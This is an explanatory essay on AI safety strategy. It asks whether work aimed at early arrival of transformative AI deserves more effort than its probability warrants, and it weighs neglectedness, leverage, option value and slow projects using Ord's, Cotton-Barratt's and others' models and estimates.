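# Should unlikely near-term AI scenarios get extra attention because early actors have more influence?

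## The argument and the terms it uses

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Nobody in the field knows when AI powerful enough to cause one will arrive, and which work is useful depends heavily on the date. A training programme that needs ten years to produce senior researchers would not help in a crisis three years away, and emergency measures tailored to today's companies may be of little use in thirty years. Some writers argue that scenarios in which AI arrives soon deserve more effort than their probability alone would justify, because few people will have worked on the problem by then and each contribution will count for more. On this view, even people who are fairly sure that advanced AI is a long way off should not plan only for the date they think most probable.

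Cotton-Barratt stated the argument explicitly for AI in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). "Soon" then meant within twenty years, or by about 2035.

### Timelines and scenarios

In this literature, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of capability. People often quote a single year instead. In *Broad timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows how much uncertainty this hides, using the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* who is known for expecting advanced AI early. Kokotajlo's distribution for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaks in 2028, but gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. It puts 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on anything later, so a planner who prepared only for the most likely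 term would have about a two in three chance of preparing for the wrong one.

Ord argues for thinking in distributions partly because of this spread within each forecaster's own view and partly because forecasters continue to disagree with each other. He compares a minister who picks a convenient date from the credible range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not.

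A timeline also needs a specified event. Ord uses the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI able to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. One reader objected that Ord's other examples of the threshold, such as AI that could take over from humanity or that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, might come years apart and would be hard to recognise. Ord agreed that the threshold is vague. But even with a precise milestone, such as AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs, planners would still have to forecast how it relates to the deadline for having solved the problem. Levin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, doubts that there is a single deadline, because the decisions that shape the outcome are probably spread over years before and after any milestone, and people have probably made some of them already.

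Transformative AI arrives before a chosen cut-off date in near-term scenarios and after it in later ones. The choice of cut-off has changed over time. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers scenarios in which AI research and development is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and counts only the first as short. Cotton-Barratt's "soon" would have included the first two. A 2015 judgement about work on AI that comes soon therefore cannot be applied in 2026 without checking which years it covered.

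### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Transformative AI might arrive soon. The chance may be small, but it is too large to ignore.
2. If it does arrive soon, people will have done less work on the problem, in total, by the time they need a solution.
3. Extra work has diminishing returns: each further unit adds less than the one before.
4. So a unit of work does more good in a near-term scenario than in a later one.
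5. So near-term scenarios deserve more effort than their probability alone suggests.

In *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?*, Kokotajlo (2020) tentatively summarized the argument: if timelines are short, AI safety may be more neglected, so work on it may have a higher expected value.

For this argument, neglectedness has to mean how little total work a problem will have received by the time its solution is needed. The word often refers to how few people work on a problem now, but that number is the same whichever scenario turns out to be real, so it cannot distinguish between them. A near-term scenario leaves fewer years for work, and if the field keeps growing, the missing years are also the ones with the most people. To illustrate the scale, a commenter on the forum post *Aspiring AI safety researchers should argmax over AGI* said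 that one researcher in a field of 300 seems more useful than one in a field of 1,500.

The growth is not guaranteed. One answer to Kokotajlo's question on LessWrong suggests that the field may be neglected in near-term scenarios and again in very late ones, because by then a long slump in AI might have emptied it or the public might have dismissed its members as doomsayers. If so, the contrast the argument relies on holds between near-term and medium-term scenarios but weakens or disappears for later ones.

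The argument has a larger gap between its premise about diminishing returns and its claim that a unit of work does more good in the near term. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that diminishing returns are not enough to make neglected work more valuable. Returns diminish over successive units of work on the same problem, but making AI safe in 2028 and making it safe in 2045 are arguably two problems, with different systems, companies, governments and amounts of warning. Suppose, for illustration, that the first year of work on the later problem does ten units of good and the thousandth year does two, while the first year on the near-term problem does only one because hardly anything can be finished in time. Returns diminish on both problems and the near-term one is far more neglected, but the next year of work still does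 more good on the later one. So the argument must also assume that the near-term problem is not much harder to make progress on. Short versions of the argument leave this assumption out.

Defenders have reasons for thinking that near-term scenarios are easier to work on. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on Ord's essay, argues that work is easier to target when the world has changed little from the present one, and that people think better about concrete, imminent problems. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord described the corresponding disadvantage of working early, which he called nearsightedness. Work done long before a threat loses value because the threat's form is still hard to see. Greenblatt also thinks near-term scenarios are riskier, and expects most work to achieve more where the risk is higher. The risk these writers mostly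 have in mind is AI takeover, in which AI systems with the wrong goals gain lasting control over humanity's future.

Neglectedness is one of several factors that affect how much good a unit of work does, and some of the others favor working on longer timelines. Forethought points out that a longer wait lets those involved build up money, staff and understanding before the critical period. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, adds that some projects, perhaps including certain international agreements, require steps that must happen in sequence, so they cannot succeed quickly however many people work on them.

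### Probability times leverage

The usual name for that quantity is leverage: the expected good done by a given amount of effort, supposing that a particular scenario is the real one. Because leverage takes the scenario as given, it leaves out how likely the scenario is, and the two have to be multiplied:

value of effort on a scenario = probability of the scenario × leverage in that scenario

Most practical decisions are about adding one more unit of work to all the work that others will do, and the value of that extra unit is called its marginal value. Cotton-Barratt's models have the same form, but they use the chance that one more unit of work solves the problem instead of leverage.

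In an invented example, someone gives a near-term scenario a 10% chance and a later scenario 90%, and can work on only one of them. The value of working on each is its probability times the leverage of that work, so near-term work is worth more only if its leverage is more than nine times as high. In general, the ratio of near-term to later leverage has to exceed (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the probability of the near-term scenario. This threshold falls quickly as *p* rises, from 19 at 5% to 4 at 20% and 1 at 50%. People who think early arrival at least as likely as not can therefore favour near-term work without any leverage advantage. The argument matters most to people who think early arrival unlikely, but they also need the largest leverage advantage to justify near-term work.

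The calculation assumes that work aimed at one scenario is worthless in the other, which is rarely true. Transfer is the degree to which work aimed at one scenario is also useful in the other. For example, near-term work might retain a third of the value of purpose-built work if AI comes late, while later-scenario work does nothing if AI comes early. With the same 10% figure, near-term work then needs six times the leverage instead of nine. Greenblatt expects transfer to run mostly in this direction, from near-term work to later scenarios. If it ran the other way, near-term work would need more than nine times the leverage.

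With more than two scenarios, the method is still to multiply the factors within each period and then compare the results. Levin does this for someone choosing between a master's degree in public policy and an immediate policy job. The first factor is "decision importance", each period's share of the decisions that matter for AI's effects. This differs from the probability that AI arrives in that period. Levin takes these shares from Greenblatt, multiplies them by assumed leverage, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

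| Period | Decision importance | Assumed leverage | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13% |

When leverage is added to decision importance, the period before 2029 goes from the smallest share to the largest, and the immediate job replaces the degree as the better choice. This reversal comes entirely from the column of multipliers. Levin took them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey inside the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, and describes them as quite possibly "totally wrong". The table is best read as a demonstration of how sensitive the answer is to leverage. The weighted shares are meant for judging a project whose benefits fall in several periods, not for deciding how to divide a budget.

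### How much extra effort

Some writers who accept the argument draw much stronger conclusions from it than others do, and it is easy to move from a weak conclusion to a strong one without noticing.

The weakest claim is that near-term scenarios should get some extra weight. This requires only that leverage be higher in those scenarios, by any margin. Delaney roughly takes this position, finding the reasons for acting on near-term scenarios "a bit stronger" and suggesting a focus on the 30th percentile of one's timeline, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society make a similar shift, which he calls hedging.

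Greenblatt goes further and holds that most people should focus on near-term scenarios. That requires either enough leverage to pass the break-even point or a high enough probability to lower that point, and Greenblatt relies on both. In the 10% example, a threefold advantage in leverage would justify giving the near-term scenario extra weight, but the next unit of work on later scenarios would still be three times as valuable. Passing the break-even point also does not settle what a whole field should do. As more people move into near-term work, it becomes less neglected and its advantage shrinks, so it may be the better choice for the next researcher but not for the hundredth. Ord suspects that the people already working on AI safety may have gone past hedging and be betting on early arrival, though he is not sure, because nobody can see the full portfolio of work.

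The formula supports being more inclined to act on the near-term scenario, but not acting as if it were certain. Kokotajlo's question can be read the stronger way because it refers to being more inclined to "act as if timelines are short", but an inclination is a matter of degree. Someone who treated a 10% scenario as certain would give no weight to what their work achieves in the other 90% of cases. A commenter on *Aspiring AI safety researchers should argmax over AGI* noted that a person certain of one year also has no reason to prefer a plan that yields evidence about timelines. The post itself uses certainty only to help the reader draft plans. The reader writes one plan for each of 2027, 2032 and 2042 as though that date were known, estimates the good each plan would do, and then chooses after weighting by probability. Fear of having been caught unprepared can also make early arrival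 feel certain, and the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists choosing the plan that minimises regret over the one that maximises impact as a common mistake.

One person may reasonably spend a whole career on a scenario they think unlikely, if others cover the rest. Cotton-Barratt had in mind a portfolio of separate efforts. Delaney thinks staff at leading AI companies and in key government posts should focus on AI arriving very early, while high-school students should focus on later dates, even if they all agree on when it is likely to arrive.

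### Early in the calendar and early deadlines

The claim that early actors have more influence can mean that people who start work in an early year, when a field is small, affect everything that comes after. It can also mean that people have more influence if the deadline turns out to come early. The premises above support only the second meaning.

Starting early can bring more influence when the deadline is later. Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years before writing *Broad timelines*, when Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, but it needed those years to grow, so Dafoe's influence depended on the deadline not being early. Nearsightedness is also a reason to put off specialised research when a threat is decades away. Ord thought it quite plausible in 2014 that such research done at once would have less than a tenth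 of the expected value of the same research done later. When a threat is two years away, there is little to gain by waiting.

A researcher who starts in 2026 has two years before transformative AI if it arrives in 2028 and thirty-four if it arrives in 2060, and cannot tell which. Research for the 2060 case can still be done in 2040, by people who will know more about what they face, but research for the 2028 case has to be done in those first two years.

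## Which work must be done now and which can wait

Ord wrote his 2014 essay for people trying to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss. He expected the effort to take decades and asked when each kind of work would do the most good. Direct work addresses a particular risk, for example by looking for ways to make a self-improving AI system safer. Capacity building produces what later direct work will need, such as skills, money, recruits, political influence and a clearer idea of where to aim. Nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing distant threats clearly, is a reason to leave direct work until the threat is closer. The other four factors in the essay favour starting some work early, and three of them favour capacity building.

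### The case for building capacity first

Ord illustrates the danger of nearsightedness by imagining a researcher who spends ten years on the safety of self-improving AI. She may then discover that AI was not the largest risk, that she had picked a minor part of the problem, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation would have achieved more. Nobody could fairly blame her for not foreseeing this, but by starting so early she exposed herself to more bad luck than she needed to. Someone who did the same research later would know more about the problem and would probably have better tools.

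Course setting means checking whether an effort is heading in the right direction and correcting it if not. The earlier this happens, the more of the later work benefits. Ord's example is a movement that trains specialists in one risk when it needs people with more general skills. He also counts his own essay as course setting.

Self-improvement covers lasting gains in what a person or an organisation can do. A degree is worth more at the start of a career than near the end, because its holder has longer to use it. Ord counts only improvements that need little upkeep, and he thinks it is especially important to make a movement less likely to collapse.

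Saving money or recruiting people now can increase the labour available later. Money in a bank or the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruitment can work faster because recruits bring in further recruits. Ord thought an early hour of recruitment could well produce a hundred hours of later work, though he warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart. A hundredfold return probably takes a long time. Forethought puts the past growth of effective altruism, the movement Ord was mainly addressing, at 10–25% a year. Through compounding at those rates alone, one hour would take 21 to 48 years to become a hundred. After three years, it would have become 1.3 to 2 hours.

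The last factor, serial depth, is the number of stages that people have to complete one after another. Builders cannot put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, and if safety research has a similar structure, the first stage has to begin long before the deadline. Of the four factors, only serial depth directly favours early research on the risk itself. Ord was less certain of it than of anything else in the essay, because the business examples he knew of suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most.

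Ord also made rough estimates of these effects. He put the loss from doing specific research too early at tenfold or more, and thought that labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction could produce ten times as much value. If both guesses measure value in the same way, an hour of capacity building in 2014 was worth at least a hundred hours of specific research that year. He derived neither figure from data or a model. But even if each is three times too high, capacity building still comes out about eleven times ahead, so his conclusion did not depend on the numbers being accurate.

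The resulting advice was to build capacity first. Ord suggested that over the coming decades the best career advice might shift from movement building and course setting to gathering flexible resources, and then to specialist technical work. Money, advocates and political influence depend least on predicting what will be needed, because people can direct them at whatever turns out to matter.

All of this assumes a distant deadline. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. The median estimate for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. He concluded that most of the risk from AI was something like 25 to 35 years away. If it were three years away instead, researchers could already see most of what they faced, recruits would have hardly any time to recruit others, and a change of course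 would benefit only the little work that remained. The same analysis would then recommend direct work at once. Ord's advice to put capacity first therefore depended on planning around a median date, even though someone whose median in 2014 was 2040 still had to give some weight to 2028. Twelve years later, in *Broad timelines*, he argued against planning this way.

Even in 2014, Ord supported doing some direct work early. Researchers may have to study a risk to find out whether it is credible, good papers can win over academics who would otherwise ignore the subject, and a movement that never gets past abstractions will struggle to raise money. Ord valued such research mainly for its effects on growth and direction. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay was cross-posted from the Global Priorities Project, one commenter wanted more of it, arguing that interesting research attracts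 people who want to do research, while talk about future research attracts people who like to talk. The commenter also thought that concrete work teaches things that planning cannot, and that the movement might disband before the time for direct work came.

A further comment there gives a short version of the near-term argument. If AI might arrive in ten years or in fifty, and much of the safety research will happen more than twenty years from now, then a researcher does a larger share of the total in the ten-year case, which is a reason to start soon. Someone replied that early researchers take the easiest results and leave the harder ones to everybody else, so the two effects should cancel. That is a fair objection to the idea that people are more useful when they start early in a long effort, but it fails in the ten-year case because AI arrives before later researchers can do the work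 the early ones left.

### Why near-term work comes first

Putting near-term work first need not leave later scenarios short of effort. Suppose the 100 researchers in a field in 2026 think transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in 2030 or 2046. If they all work on the 2030 scenario until then and AI does not arrive, they still have sixteen years to work on the 2046 scenario, which gets 1,600 person-years in total, while the 2030 scenario gets 400. If they instead split evenly between the two until 2030, the totals are 1,800 and 200. The later scenario gets far more work either way, and any growth in the field widens the gap.

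Delaney makes a related point about option value, the ability to change plans later. Someone who prepares for transformative AI in 2028 can make a new plan if the year passes without it, but someone who prepares for 2045 has no time to replan if it arrives in 2028. Guessing too early therefore does less harm than guessing too late, which counts in favour of near-term work even for people who think early arrival is unlikely.

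But an option has value only if its holder eventually uses it, and it is hard to say when that would be. Ord expects the uncertainty about dates to last until the events are almost upon us. If he is right, people will get no clear signal to stop preparing for the near term. They will have only a series of uneventful years to go on, which may not change their reasoning much. A planner who always sees a one in four chance of transformative AI within three years has the same reason to put off a ten-year training programme in 2026, 2029, 2032 and 2035. Yet a programme started in 2026 would have been turning out senior researchers by 2036. So anyone who relies on option value also needs to set a rule for when to switch to slow work, or reserve some effort for it from the beginning.

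### How much of the near-term world people can see

Nearsightedness is also less of a problem for near-term work because planners can better predict the conditions they will face. Levin's summary of Greenblatt's case in *Timelines to what?* says that people planning for the next few years probably already know which countries and companies are most likely to develop powerful AI, which general techniques they will use, and which politicians will be in charge. Forethought describes a world in which companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027. In that world, one of today's leading American companies would very likely build transformative AI, governments and most industries would have adopted little AI by then, and there would be no binding international agreement on AI. People can write detailed plans for that world using safety techniques that are ready to apply.

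Ord's 2026 essay shows how quickly current assumptions about AI could become outdated. By 2035, he suggests, a burst bubble may have eliminated today's leading companies. American export controls may have backfired by pushing China to build its own chip industry, and China may have invaded Taiwan, the West's biggest source of chips. Double-digit unemployment may have changed what regulation voters will accept. The technology may be different too, since nine years before Ord wrote there were no large language models, and nobody had yet published the transformer, the network design behind them.

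He concludes that people who take later worlds seriously should spend less time following daily AI news and put less faith in plans that depend on present conditions. He also thinks they should be slower to compromise their values to please whoever currently runs the companies and governments, and should avoid statements that will discredit them if AI comes late. A field that stakes its reputation on early AI may have little influence left in 2035, a risk that defenders of near-term work rarely consider.

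Decision-makers may not listen even when we know who they are. Delaney notes that people who think the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to heed advice on AI safety have a reason to plan for longer timelines. For policy work aimed at that administration, the near-term scenario may be the easiest to predict but the hardest to influence. This is less of a problem for people inside AI companies, whose policy and governance work Delaney thinks can matter even on very short timelines. Delaney expects policy work in China and in middle-sized powers to matter more on longer timelines.

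### What near-term work is worth if AI comes late

In a March 2026 reply to Ord, Greenblatt wrote that he expected work focused on early AI to transfer "pretty well" in most areas, and usually to do little harm if AI comes late. He gave no examples, so this is only one experienced researcher's judgement.

Forethought disputes that near-term scenarios are obviously the best place to have an impact, but accepts that direct work on them builds a research community that could go on to other problems. Outreach to high-school students has no such second use if fully automated AI research arrives in 2027.

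Some work aimed at later worlds is more worth doing now than other work. Levin's *Timelines to what?* contrasts a master's degree with research on the AI of the distant future. The degree is fairly flexible and helps in most worlds where AI does not arrive before graduation. The research has to speculate about systems and circumstances that may look nothing like the present, and many more people will be available to do it later. This is close to Ord's view in 2014 that general resources keep their value better than specific results.

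A new AI method is the most serious threat to the future usefulness of today's research. Delaney mentions that advanced AI might come from something other than language models, after a deep slump in the field. A technique for monitoring today's models might then be almost useless. But researchers don't yet know what the new method would be, so the possibility also counts against doing specific research for later scenarios now. It favours things that do not depend on the method, such as trained people, institutions, money and perhaps some very general theory. Greenblatt's claim probably holds in a narrower form. Technical results about current systems may well transfer to 2032 and transfer badly to 2045, but the people who produced them will still know how to do research.

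Work aimed at early AI might also do harm. One reader replied to Greenblatt that Anthropic and other AI companies justify working at the frontier by saying that powerful AI may come soon and that they can help make it safe. The reader added that this work pushes the frontier forward. Another reader doubted that such arguments affect companies that exist to build advanced AI anyway. If the first reader is right, some work meant to prepare for early AI makes early AI more likely and takes away years that slower projects need. Greenblatt wrote that people focused on early AI should keep thinking about the downsides their work would have if powerful AI arrives later.

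### Work that nobody can rush at the end

Delaney says the argument about option value doesn't apply to slow sequential projects, such as community building. Forethought gives several examples of such projects. Supporting a candidate for a state office can put a sympathetic politician in a powerful national post by 2035, but is very unlikely to do so by 2027. A strong AI safety field in China would take a long time to develop, and it would matter more if advanced AI arrives later, when China is more likely to lead. Governments have to agree that a problem exists before they can negotiate an international treaty, and they have to negotiate one before anyone can set up inspections.

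Work for later AI scenarios can also be urgent if it takes a long time. A ten-year training programme started in 2026 would produce results from 2036, and one started in 2029 would produce them from 2039. The three-year delay does harm only if AI arrives between 2036 and 2039, because before 2036 both versions would be too late, and after 2039 the delayed version would still be in time. For a one-year project on the safety of current systems, the same delay does harm only if AI arrives between 2027 and 2030. Delaying either project could do harm, so choosing between them depends on how likely AI is to arrive in each interval and how much good each project would do then. A short project for a distant date, such as a one-year study of how to monitor the AI systems of 2045, can wait with little harm.

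How much work has this serial structure is uncertain. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives reasons for caution about the common hope that a large workforce of AI researchers will do the remaining safety research quickly at the end. Standard economic models of automated research assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, argues that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the supply of researchers or the technology for dividing up their work and combining the results. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, and then probably repeat the process several times. Similarly, more chips let an AI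 company run more experiments at once, but parts of each experiment have to wait for earlier parts to finish.

If this applies to safety research, a million AI researchers could still run out of time. But Trammell also argues that AI workers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because each new copy can start with everything the others know, and that the same limits might slow AI development, which would leave more time for everything else. He expects automation to speed up research greatly in many areas, and he stresses that hardly anyone has measured how well research can be divided among many workers. One test he proposes is to give ever larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period and see when the extra agents start duplicating each other's work.

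Whether safety research is harder to divide among workers than research that makes AI more capable may matter more than the absolute limit on dividing it. If it is harder to divide, a late rush of workers will help capability research more. The online discussion *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?* attributes the view that safety research is harder to divide to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, and cites an interview in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano appears to reject it. Without better evidence, the need to do some work in sequence is a reason to start some foundational research now, but a weak basis for deciding how much.

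Which work can wait also depends on how the transition to advanced AI unfolds. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* considers a path on which AI systems rapidly improve themselves while the rest of the world still looks much as it does today. On that path, it makes sense to prepare now for automating safety research, and perhaps for a coordinated slowdown. It also makes sense to leave most other preparation until superintelligent AI can help. If AI transforms the economy first, it will be a much larger political issue by the time anyone builds general AI, and governments may struggle to keep up, so waiting to strengthen them looks riskier.

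Careers also take time. Delaney points out that many people in AI safety are still junior, so they will have more influence if AI comes later. *Timelines to what?* includes Levin's example of a student considering a master's degree from January 2027 to December 2028, which would make them 40% more effective in each year afterwards until 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, seven years of work without the degree are worth the same as five years with it. If the years are weighted by decision importance instead of assuming a single arrival date, the degree is the better choice, but applying the threefold multiplier to the years before 2029 reverses the result.

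On the same estimates, however, the degree stops being worthwhile once leverage before 2029 is more than 1.2 times that of the following eight years. If the advantage is threefold, the degree would have to double the student's effectiveness to make up for the two missed years. So even if young people's influence will grow, a fairly modest leverage advantage is enough to justify starting work at once.

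### Hedging, betting and slow projects

Ord's practical argument in *Broad timelines* depends on the difference between hedging against early AI and betting on it. Hedging becomes betting when people give up projects that would do a great deal of good if AI arrives later. A single emergency plan could belong to either strategy, so the two can be distinguished only by looking at all the projects a community supports.

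One reader of the essay disputed that the AI safety community has hedged well. The reader argued that the community does too little to delay powerful AI. The reader also argued that researchers who study problems other than alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) almost never ask how anyone would solve those problems if AI came early. If that is accurate, the community could talk about early AI constantly and still have few plans that would work if it happened.

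How much to focus on early AI also depends on how likely a catastrophe seems, even among people who agree that earlier AI is more dangerous. Delaney observes that for someone who thinks a catastrophe fairly unlikely, much of the danger may come from AI arriving unusually early. Half the risk might come from the earliest 20% of their probability distribution for AI's arrival, so they have reason to concentrate on the near term. Someone who thinks a catastrophe very likely may expect humanity to survive mainly if AI comes late, and may do more good by improving the chances in those scenarios.

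The slow projects on Ord's list include founding a research field, organisation or movement, writing a book, doing foundational research, completing a PhD, changing careers, rising through a large institution and training students. He thinks people working on transformative AI probably undervalue projects that need five years or more. His main example is Giving What We Can, which he and the philosopher William MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to give much of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people had joined by 2026. Because Ord chooses projects that succeeded, his examples show how much a slow project can achieve but are little help in estimating how often one succeeds.

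Ord's most precise example is a book, which he estimates takes about five years to go from planning to real influence. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so a book keeps 80% of the expected value it would have without that deadline. After *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, Ord thought there was no time for another, but he now believes he gave that argument too much weight. Greenblatt, who puts the chance of fully automated AI research within five years at about 50%, would have to cut the book's value by up to half.

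The 80% figure covers only the risk that the book comes too late, not what the author could have done instead. Ord acknowledges that direct work may be worth more now because so few people are doing it. Suppose that a quick project does one unit of good if AI arrives after the five years, and three units if it arrives before. With Ord's one in five chance of early arrival, the quick project is worth 1.4 units on average, so the book has to do at least 1.75 units of good in the later worlds to match it. If the quick project did one unit in both cases, the book would need only 1.25. In this example, the risk of missing the deadline raises what the book must achieve by 0.25 units, and the extra leverage of early work raises it by another 0.5.

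Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after these adjustments, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next. A book has to be at least 1.75 times as good as the alternative to remain the better choice, so one that is three times as good qualifies and one that is 1.5 times as good does not.

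## Models of diminishing returns

The threefold advantage for quick near-term work in the book example was an assumption. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt tried to derive such a figure, starting from the great uncertainty about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. The answer depends on how fast returns diminish, and on whether people value the work for its results or for the further work it attracts.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

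The derivation comes from a 2014 post by Cotton-Barratt on one-off problems whose difficulty nobody can estimate even to within a factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. In the model, each problem is solved all at once when total work reaches an unknown threshold, and any work short of that achieves nothing. As a rough test, a problem is of this kind if no tenfold range of difficulty has more than a 30% chance of containing the threshold.

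Someone that ignorant might as well treat every order of magnitude within the plausible range as equally likely. If the range runs from *A* units of work to *B*, the chance that a total of *x* units is enough equals the fraction of the range, on a logarithmic scale, that *x* has covered:

chance of success with *x* units = ln(*x*/*A*) / ln(*B*/*A*)

The slope of that curve is the chance that one more unit makes the difference:

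chance that one more unit solves the problem = 1 / (*x* × ln(*B*/*A*))

Since ln(*B*/*A*) is fixed, the value of one more unit is proportional to 1/*x*. Economists call this pattern logarithmic returns, and under it every doubling of the total is worth the same. Suppose making AI safe could take anything from 100 to 100,000 person-years. Each doubling within that range then adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success. At a total of 400 person-years, the chance is 20%, and one more person-year adds 0.036 points. At 4,000, the chance is 53%, and one more adds 0.0036 points.

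For a problem with a deadline, *x* is the total work people will have done by then, so 1/*x* measures how neglected the problem is.

The 1/*x* pattern does not depend on the exact shape of the distribution. Knowing that the work so far has failed rules out the easiest possibilities, which makes the next unit of work slightly more likely to succeed. With a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very hard cases, its chance of success is α/*x*, where α describes how thick the tail is.

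The pattern does not hold when people know something definite about the difficulty. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task with a predictable component that takes 1,000 units of work, so any total below 1,000 fails. If AI safety included 1,000 person-years of such work, perhaps in testing and engineering, and a near-term scenario allowed only 400, one more person-year would not help in that scenario, however neglected it was.

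The same pattern can arise across a whole research field. Cotton-Barratt supposes that a field contains many problems, with about the same number at each order of magnitude of difficulty, and that harder problems are no more valuable to solve. If researchers do the easiest first, the problems at each successive order of magnitude take ten times as much effort to solve and bring the same total benefit. Some historical evidence supports this. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries had accumulated at a steady rate while the resources going into science grew exponentially. Approvals of new drugs in the United States have followed a similar pattern. Logarithmic returns would produce both trends, though other causes could also explain the drug figures.

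### Direct work and growth

Cotton-Barratt applied this to two problems. S is the safety problem people face if roughly human-level AI arrives within twenty years, counting from 2015, and L is the one they face if it arrives twenty to seventy years out. The direct-work model assumes that an extra unit of work today has no effect on how much work others do. The value of that unit on S compared with L is then

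v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)]

Here p is the probability of facing the problem, n is the relevance of work done today, which nearsightedness reduces, and r is the total work on the problem by the time people need a solution, adjusted for relevance. L is in the numerator of the ratio of totals because an extra unit of work is worth less as the total rises. A fuller version of the formula also compares how widely each problem's difficulty could range. Cotton-Barratt left that out of the main model because it matters little. Even if one problem's difficulty spanned six orders of magnitude and the other's three, the answer would change only by a factor of two.

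The growth model makes the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work in proportion to what already exists. Suppose people have done 100 person-years on a problem. One more raises the total by 1%, and if the field grows in proportion, the total is still 1% higher in 2030 or in 2060. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase is worth the same at either date. So the deadline drops out, and the comparison depends only on probability and on h, the work people have done so far:

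v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [h(L)/h(S)]

This removes the main premise of the near-term argument. It no longer matters that the later problem will receive far more work in total, because an early contribution to it grows along with the rest of that work. Near-term work can still be more valuable if people have neglected it so far, but its advantage would then come from that neglect rather than from the early deadline.

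Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute to estimate the models' inputs. Eight estimated the ratio of probabilities after a discussion. Five estimated each of the other ratios, without discussion.

| Ratio | Estimates | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 8 | 0.17–1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 5 | 0.5–3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the deadline, later to soon | 5 | 1.4–30 | 10 |
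| Work done so far, later to soon | 5 | 1–10 | 3 |

With the researchers' medians, the direct-work model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of near-term work is about three times as valuable as a unit of later-scenario work. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so later-scenario work is about 1.5 times as valuable as near-term work. At a probability ratio of 0.22, near-term work breaks even if it has about 4.5 times the leverage of later work. The medians imply that it has 15 times the leverage in the direct-work model and 3 times in the growth model.

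Extreme estimates can reverse the result of either model. The direct-work model gives 0.12 with the lowest figure for every ratio, which makes later work about eight times as valuable as near-term work, and 153 with the highest figures. The growth model ranges from 0.17 to 17. These ranges exaggerate the disagreement, since no single researcher necessarily gave all the lowest or all the highest estimates. Changing one ratio at a time is more informative. The direct-work result then reverses under only one estimate, that later scenarios will receive just 1.4 times as much work. The growth model is less stable. It would favour near-term work under two of the five estimates of past work, or under the highest estimate of the probability ratio.

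Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The firmest conclusion was that neither kind of work is better than the other by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in either is often better than a typical one in the other. That seems right, and most of the disagreement in the table doesn't affect it. The suggestion that the field should shift towards near-term work was weaker, and Cotton-Barratt presented it as such.

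Matching each model to a kind of work is probably more useful than averaging them. The direct-work model roughly fits a researcher who solves a technical problem that nobody follows up. The growth model better fits someone who recruits and trains other researchers, and Cotton-Barratt concluded that people working on later scenarios should put much of their effort into attracting more attention and work. The growth model assumes exponential growth until the deadline, so if the field levels off first, recruiting for later scenarios achieves less than the model implies.

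Anyone using the formulas in 2026 needs new estimates, especially of the ratio of total work, because the 2035 cut-off is only nine years away.

### If returns diminish more slowly

Cotton-Barratt warned that the results of these models depend a good deal on the assumption of logarithmic returns. One way to test this is to assume that the value of one more unit of work falls as *x* to the power −*k*, where *x* is the amount of work done. Logarithmic returns correspond to *k* = 1. If *k* is 0, returns do not diminish, and if it is 0.5, total benefits grow with the square root of the work. The last factor in the direct-work model becomes 10 to the power *k*, and the other medians stay the same.

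| *k* | Value of near-term work relative to later work |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.375 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 1.04 |
| 0.75 | 1.86 |
| 1 | 3.3 |

The two kinds of work are equally valuable when *k* is about 0.48, so the case for focusing on the near term holds only if returns diminish about as fast as a square root or faster.

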